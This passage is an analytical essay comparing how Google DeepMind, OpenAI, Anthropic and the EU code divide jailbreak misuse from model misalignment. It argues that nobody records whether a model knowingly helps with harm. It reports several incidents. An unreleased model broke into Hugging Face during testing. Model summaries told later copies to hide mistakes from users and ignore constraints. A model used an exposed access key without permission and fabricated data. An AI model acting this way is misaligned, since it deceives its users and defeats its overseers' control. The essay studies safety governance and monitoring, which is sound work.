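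The factors that the company may weigh also differ between misuse and misalignment. For misuse, they include what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections, releasing Google's adds less danger, because an attacker could already use the rival's. That is a reasonable way to estimate harm to the public, but the rival's weaker protections don't affect whether Google's model knowingly helps criminals. The misalignment factors leave out rival models and include the model's own propensity to misbehave. A developer that reclassified jailbreaks from misuse to misalignment would therefore have reason to look at different evidence, even if it kept the same filters.

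The protections against misalignment may include alignment training, auditing, monitoring, and limits on what the model can do, "in addition to measures for preventing large-scale misuse". A model that is very good at AI research could therefore get both sets of protections. Google DeepMind also wants to know whether outsiders or the model itself could circumvent the safeguards. This is the framework's clearest overlap between misuse and misalignment, but it applies only after a model reaches one of the thresholds for stealth or AI research.

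Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon separates the two subjects in much the same way. It puts jailbreak severity and robustness under "Misuse Safeguards", with subsections on hacking and on chemical and biological harm. Its "Alignment Assessment", which covers behaviour such as cheating and overreach, comes under "Loss of Control". The report assesses harmful manipulation as a misuse risk but has no subsection on jailbreaks that elicit it.

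### Employees, internal models and unnamed decision-makers

Google DeepMind requires deployment protections against misuse only for models that it releases outside the company. Its protections against misalignment also apply to high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's security systems or automating AI research. It explains that misuse and misalignment could lead to severe harm through different kinds of deployment. A misaligned model could do serious damage even if it were used only inside Google, while most people who might want a model's help with a weapon are outside the company.

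The framework does address employees who misuse a model. Google DeepMind concludes that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models at the misuse thresholds, and the new standard may include dedicated teams that look for insider threats. But that standard is meant to stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, not to stop an employee from asking the model for help with a crime.

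The governance section is one short paragraph. It states that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities at every level, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate concerns. Elsewhere, the framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function", but it never names a team or role. The GovAI post criticizes the framework for leaving unclear who makes which decision, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

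A company may have good reasons to keep team names out of a document it revises about once a year. According to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Google planned to move about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks out of DeepMind and into its public policy unit, starting in September 2026. If the April framework had named their department, it would have been out of date within five months. Naming a job title or a committee would stay accurate for longer and still let outsiders know who has to answer for a decision.

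### OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU code

Published safety frameworks are now common. METR, an AI evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023, and an earlier edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, much as Google's framework does. But it doesn't give misalignment a separate trigger like stealth, so a single dangerous ability can call for both kinds of safeguard. It also names a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. This makes it clearer who is involved than in Google's framework, though the group isn't responsible for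 jailbreaks in particular.

OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, for example, discusses robustness against cyber abuse under one heading, and alignment and monitoring under another. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for models released to the public. Here too, misuse becomes a prominent concern mainly when outsiders get access.

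In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in is a good argument for more internal protection against models acting on their own, but a weaker one for protection against misuse by employees, since no employee had asked for the attack.

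Anthropic also treats looking for jailbreaks as work against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method that could find as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. The goal covered the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic completed it in October after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This is a demanding test of the classifiers, but it is not designed to show whether Claude would have helped without them.

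Anthropic examines Claude's own conduct separately, for example in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that the company carries out the policy. According to the GovAI post, Anthropic has since committed to publishing risk reports and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI also now have separate documents for complying with Californian and European law, according to the same post, but Google does not. Someone looking for the rule on a particular jailbreak may therefore have to consult several documents.

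The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The list is nearly the same as Google's, and the code likewise calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks.

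The code comes closer to addressing knowing compliance in its list of model propensities that can lead to these risks. They include misalignment with human intentions and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. A model that recognises a crime and helps anyway fits the description of lawlessness well. Under the code, companies should also decide who owns the management of severe risks and who oversees it. However, the code covers systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, so a lawless model matters mainly as a possible cause of something much worse than one fraud.

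### Five cases under Google's framework

The table applies version 3.1 to five cases. "Unassigned" means the framework doesn't give anyone the task, although somebody at Google may be doing it.

| Case | Trigger | Protections that follow | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a public model for help with a weapon, and the model is above the threshold | Weapons capability | Safety training, monitoring, jailbreak patching, identity checks and a safety case | Recording whether the model recognised the harm |
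| A user obtains a scam message aimed at one pensioner | None | None from the framework; other Google policies may apply | Preventing the fraud and studying why the model helped |
| An employee gets harmful help from an internal model | A misuse threshold, but it requires no deployment protections for internal use | Background checks and access limits; more for high-risk uses of a model above a misalignment threshold | Testing whether the model refuses employees |
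| One AI agent passes a harmful instruction to another | A misuse domain if an attacker started it; stealth or AI research ability if the first agent did | Monitoring and, for misalignment, limits on what the agents can do | Tracing the instruction and deciding whether the second agent should have refused it |
| A model recognises a plain harmful request and fulfils it | Only dangerous capability in a named domain | The same as for the weapons case, or none | Finding out why recognition didn't lead to refusal |

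The framework handles the weapons case best. Several layers of protection are in place before release, and the company can update them when it learns of new attacks. A safeguards team could do this well without asking what the model had recognised. The lack of a record of that would matter later, when someone had to choose how to fix the model itself.

The scam message could conceivably fall under harmful manipulation, but the threshold requires additional harm at a severe scale. A model that could drain the savings of thousands of people might qualify, but deceiving one pensioner would not be enough. A model that writes an ordinary scam email also may not be especially good at manipulation. Safeguards that Google built for other reasons might still protect the victim, since general refusal training also covers fraud.

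In the employee's case, the answer depends on what the model is for. If Google uses it to automate AI research and it has reached one of the thresholds for misalignment, the protections may include measures against large-scale misuse. If it is an ordinary internal assistant, the framework relies on access controls, which work only if the company has judged the employee correctly. A model that refused obviously criminal requests would be a second safeguard, but companies sometimes want internal models that refuse less, such as the helpful-only GPT-4o OpenAI used in its research.

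The case with two agents is hardest to classify because nobody may know where the instruction came from. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries to help them continue a task later, and included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Another unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries, including some to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI confirmed 27 affected summaries, according to 澎湃新闻's *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. No outsider had planted these instructions. In the Hephaestus hacking system, by contrast, criminals gave more than a dozen agents their tasks.

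An agent told to hide an error might see the same words in both situations. Google's framework classifies the risk by its source, which is sensible for choosing defences but doesn't much help the agent receiving the instruction. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) instead groups together a willingness to help with serious crime and a susceptibility to injected instructions, as two behaviours that increased earlier models' "abuse potential". It therefore covers the receiving model's conduct in one place, although under a heading about abuse.

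In the last case, the user just asks, without a jailbreak. If the subject is a nerve agent and the model is above the weapons threshold, someone will probably notice a high rate of compliance in testing. Nothing in the framework applies if the subject is tax fraud. Whether the model recognizes the harm makes no difference in either case, even though that recognition is what makes the case misalignment under Google DeepMind's own 2025 definition. The two documents are consistent, because the company limits the framework to specific scenarios in which misalignment could cause significant or severe harm, but the framework therefore covers far less misalignment than the paper's definition does.

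### The argument that nobody owns it

Safeguards teams mostly look for users who obtain something dangerous, while alignment teams mostly look for models that deceive or disobey people. A model that recognises a crime and helps with it is obeying its user, so the alignment team's tests may miss this behaviour. If the crime is minor, the safeguards team may give it little attention. Knowing compliance could then go unexamined even if both teams did their jobs well.

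Some of OpenAI's tools show how this could happen. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. The monitor concentrates on consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data, and can stop a conversation. An agent that moved stolen data exactly as a thief had asked could pass this check because it had interpreted the instructions correctly. If the monitor stops an agent, OpenAI advises the developer to show the available information to the user or operator responsible for the task, who in this case might be the thief.

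A similar weakness could affect research on real conversations. OpenAI's alignment researchers started their search for misalignment with conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This is a clever way to find failures that users notice, but it would probably be much worse at finding knowing compliance, because a scammer who gets a good scam message has no reason to be upset.

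OpenAI's public programme for reporting safety problems excludes jailbreaks as well. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the company sometimes runs private jailbreak programmes focused on certain types of harm, such as biological risks. An outsider who finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with fraud may therefore have no obvious programme to submit it to.

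Each of these choices makes sense. The monitor protects honest users from agents that go wrong, and a public bounty for every jailbreak would probably attract many trivial reports. OpenAI also runs other safety checks that might catch the thief. So these examples make the gap plausible, but they don't show that harmful requests get through all of OpenAI's defences unnoticed.

### Replies to the argument

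One reply is that safety frameworks are supposed to cover only severe risks. A framework meant to prevent mass casualties would be less useful if it also had to deal with every scam email, and the people who run it would have less time for weapons. This is a good reason not to add fraud to the list of capability thresholds, but a less convincing reason to ignore evidence from fraud cases. Nobody has yet shown that models that readily help with small crimes are more likely to help with large ones, but recording whether a model recognized the harm in a request would be an easy way to start finding out.

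Defenders of the frameworks can also point to the companies' other rules. Google DeepMind says on its website that Google's wider safety practices cover risks outside the framework. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as detailed guidelines with explicit safety constraints and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" of principles. These documents apply to ordinary conversations, whatever the model's capability level.

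This largely answers the criticism that companies have no rules against helping with a small fraud, but it doesn't settle who investigates why a model breaks those rules. A tester can record that an answer violated the Model Spec without learning whether the model was deceived, missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, but a count of violations combines them.

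The areas also overlap, so two teams may cover the same case. OpenAI's alignment researchers treat violations of the Model Spec as signs of misalignment, and the Model Spec's safety constraints also concern harmful content. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) defines misalignment as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values, which clearly includes knowing compliance. Overlap is reassuring when both teams examine the case, but each may instead assume that the other will. Public documents don't show which happens more often.

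Given these replies, the argument that companies neglect the harm itself is weak. The argument that they could misdiagnose why the model complied is stronger, because none of the rules described here require anyone to record whether the model recognised the harm and to pass that information to the people who train it.

### What could close the gap

OpenAI already has part of a shared incident review. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. According to 澎湃新闻, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff investigate it together. They sort cases by whether they are ready for disclosure, need a small investigation or need a large one. A case need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern, and OpenAI can publish it before fully understanding it. The process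 covers both deployed models and those in training.

These rules would suit knowing compliance well, since a single scam message could qualify even if a filter had blocked it. But none of the first six reports involved a user with harmful aims. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up data it couldn't find. In another, agents that couldn't read each other's files shared them on a public website. A company could extend such a review to jailbreaks by having the safeguards team submit any case where the model's reasoning or internal activity suggested that it had recognised the harm.

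Outside reviewers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Because their work covers all three areas, they could compare what a filter blocked with what the model would write. Whether they do depends on the scope they agree with OpenAI.

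A named joint owner for knowing compliance is also still a proposal. Existing posts and committees have much broader duties. Like a shared reviewer, an owner would need real authority to make a difference. The job need not be full-time. The head of refusal training might be a natural choice, because most fixes for knowing compliance would fall to that team anyway.

The companies have most of the technology for a test that records whether a model recognizes a request as harmful. OpenAI now runs classifiers on the internal activity of its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. The classifiers check every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Anthropic's self-assessment system is even closer to such a test, since it already records whether Claude thinks a request may be harmful and whether Claude refused.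 A conversation in which Claude thought the request might be harmful but did not refuse is a possible case of knowing compliance, and Anthropic could pass such records to its alignment researchers.

Such a record would contain errors, so researchers would have to check a sample, either with probes or by repeating the requests with the harm stated openly. They would also have to keep the answers out of the training signal, as with a monitor's verdicts on written reasoning.

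Of these remedies, the test should probably come first. Its results would let a company see how often knowing compliance happens before deciding whether to assign an owner. Without them, an owner or review board would have to argue about individual transcripts. Google could introduce the test by requiring, in its next framework, that testers record whether the model recognised the request as harmful whenever a red team's jailbreak succeeds. At first, this would cover only weapons and hacking, where Google already tests for jailbreaks, and would leave out the scam message. But the extra work would be small, because the testers would already have the successful attacks.
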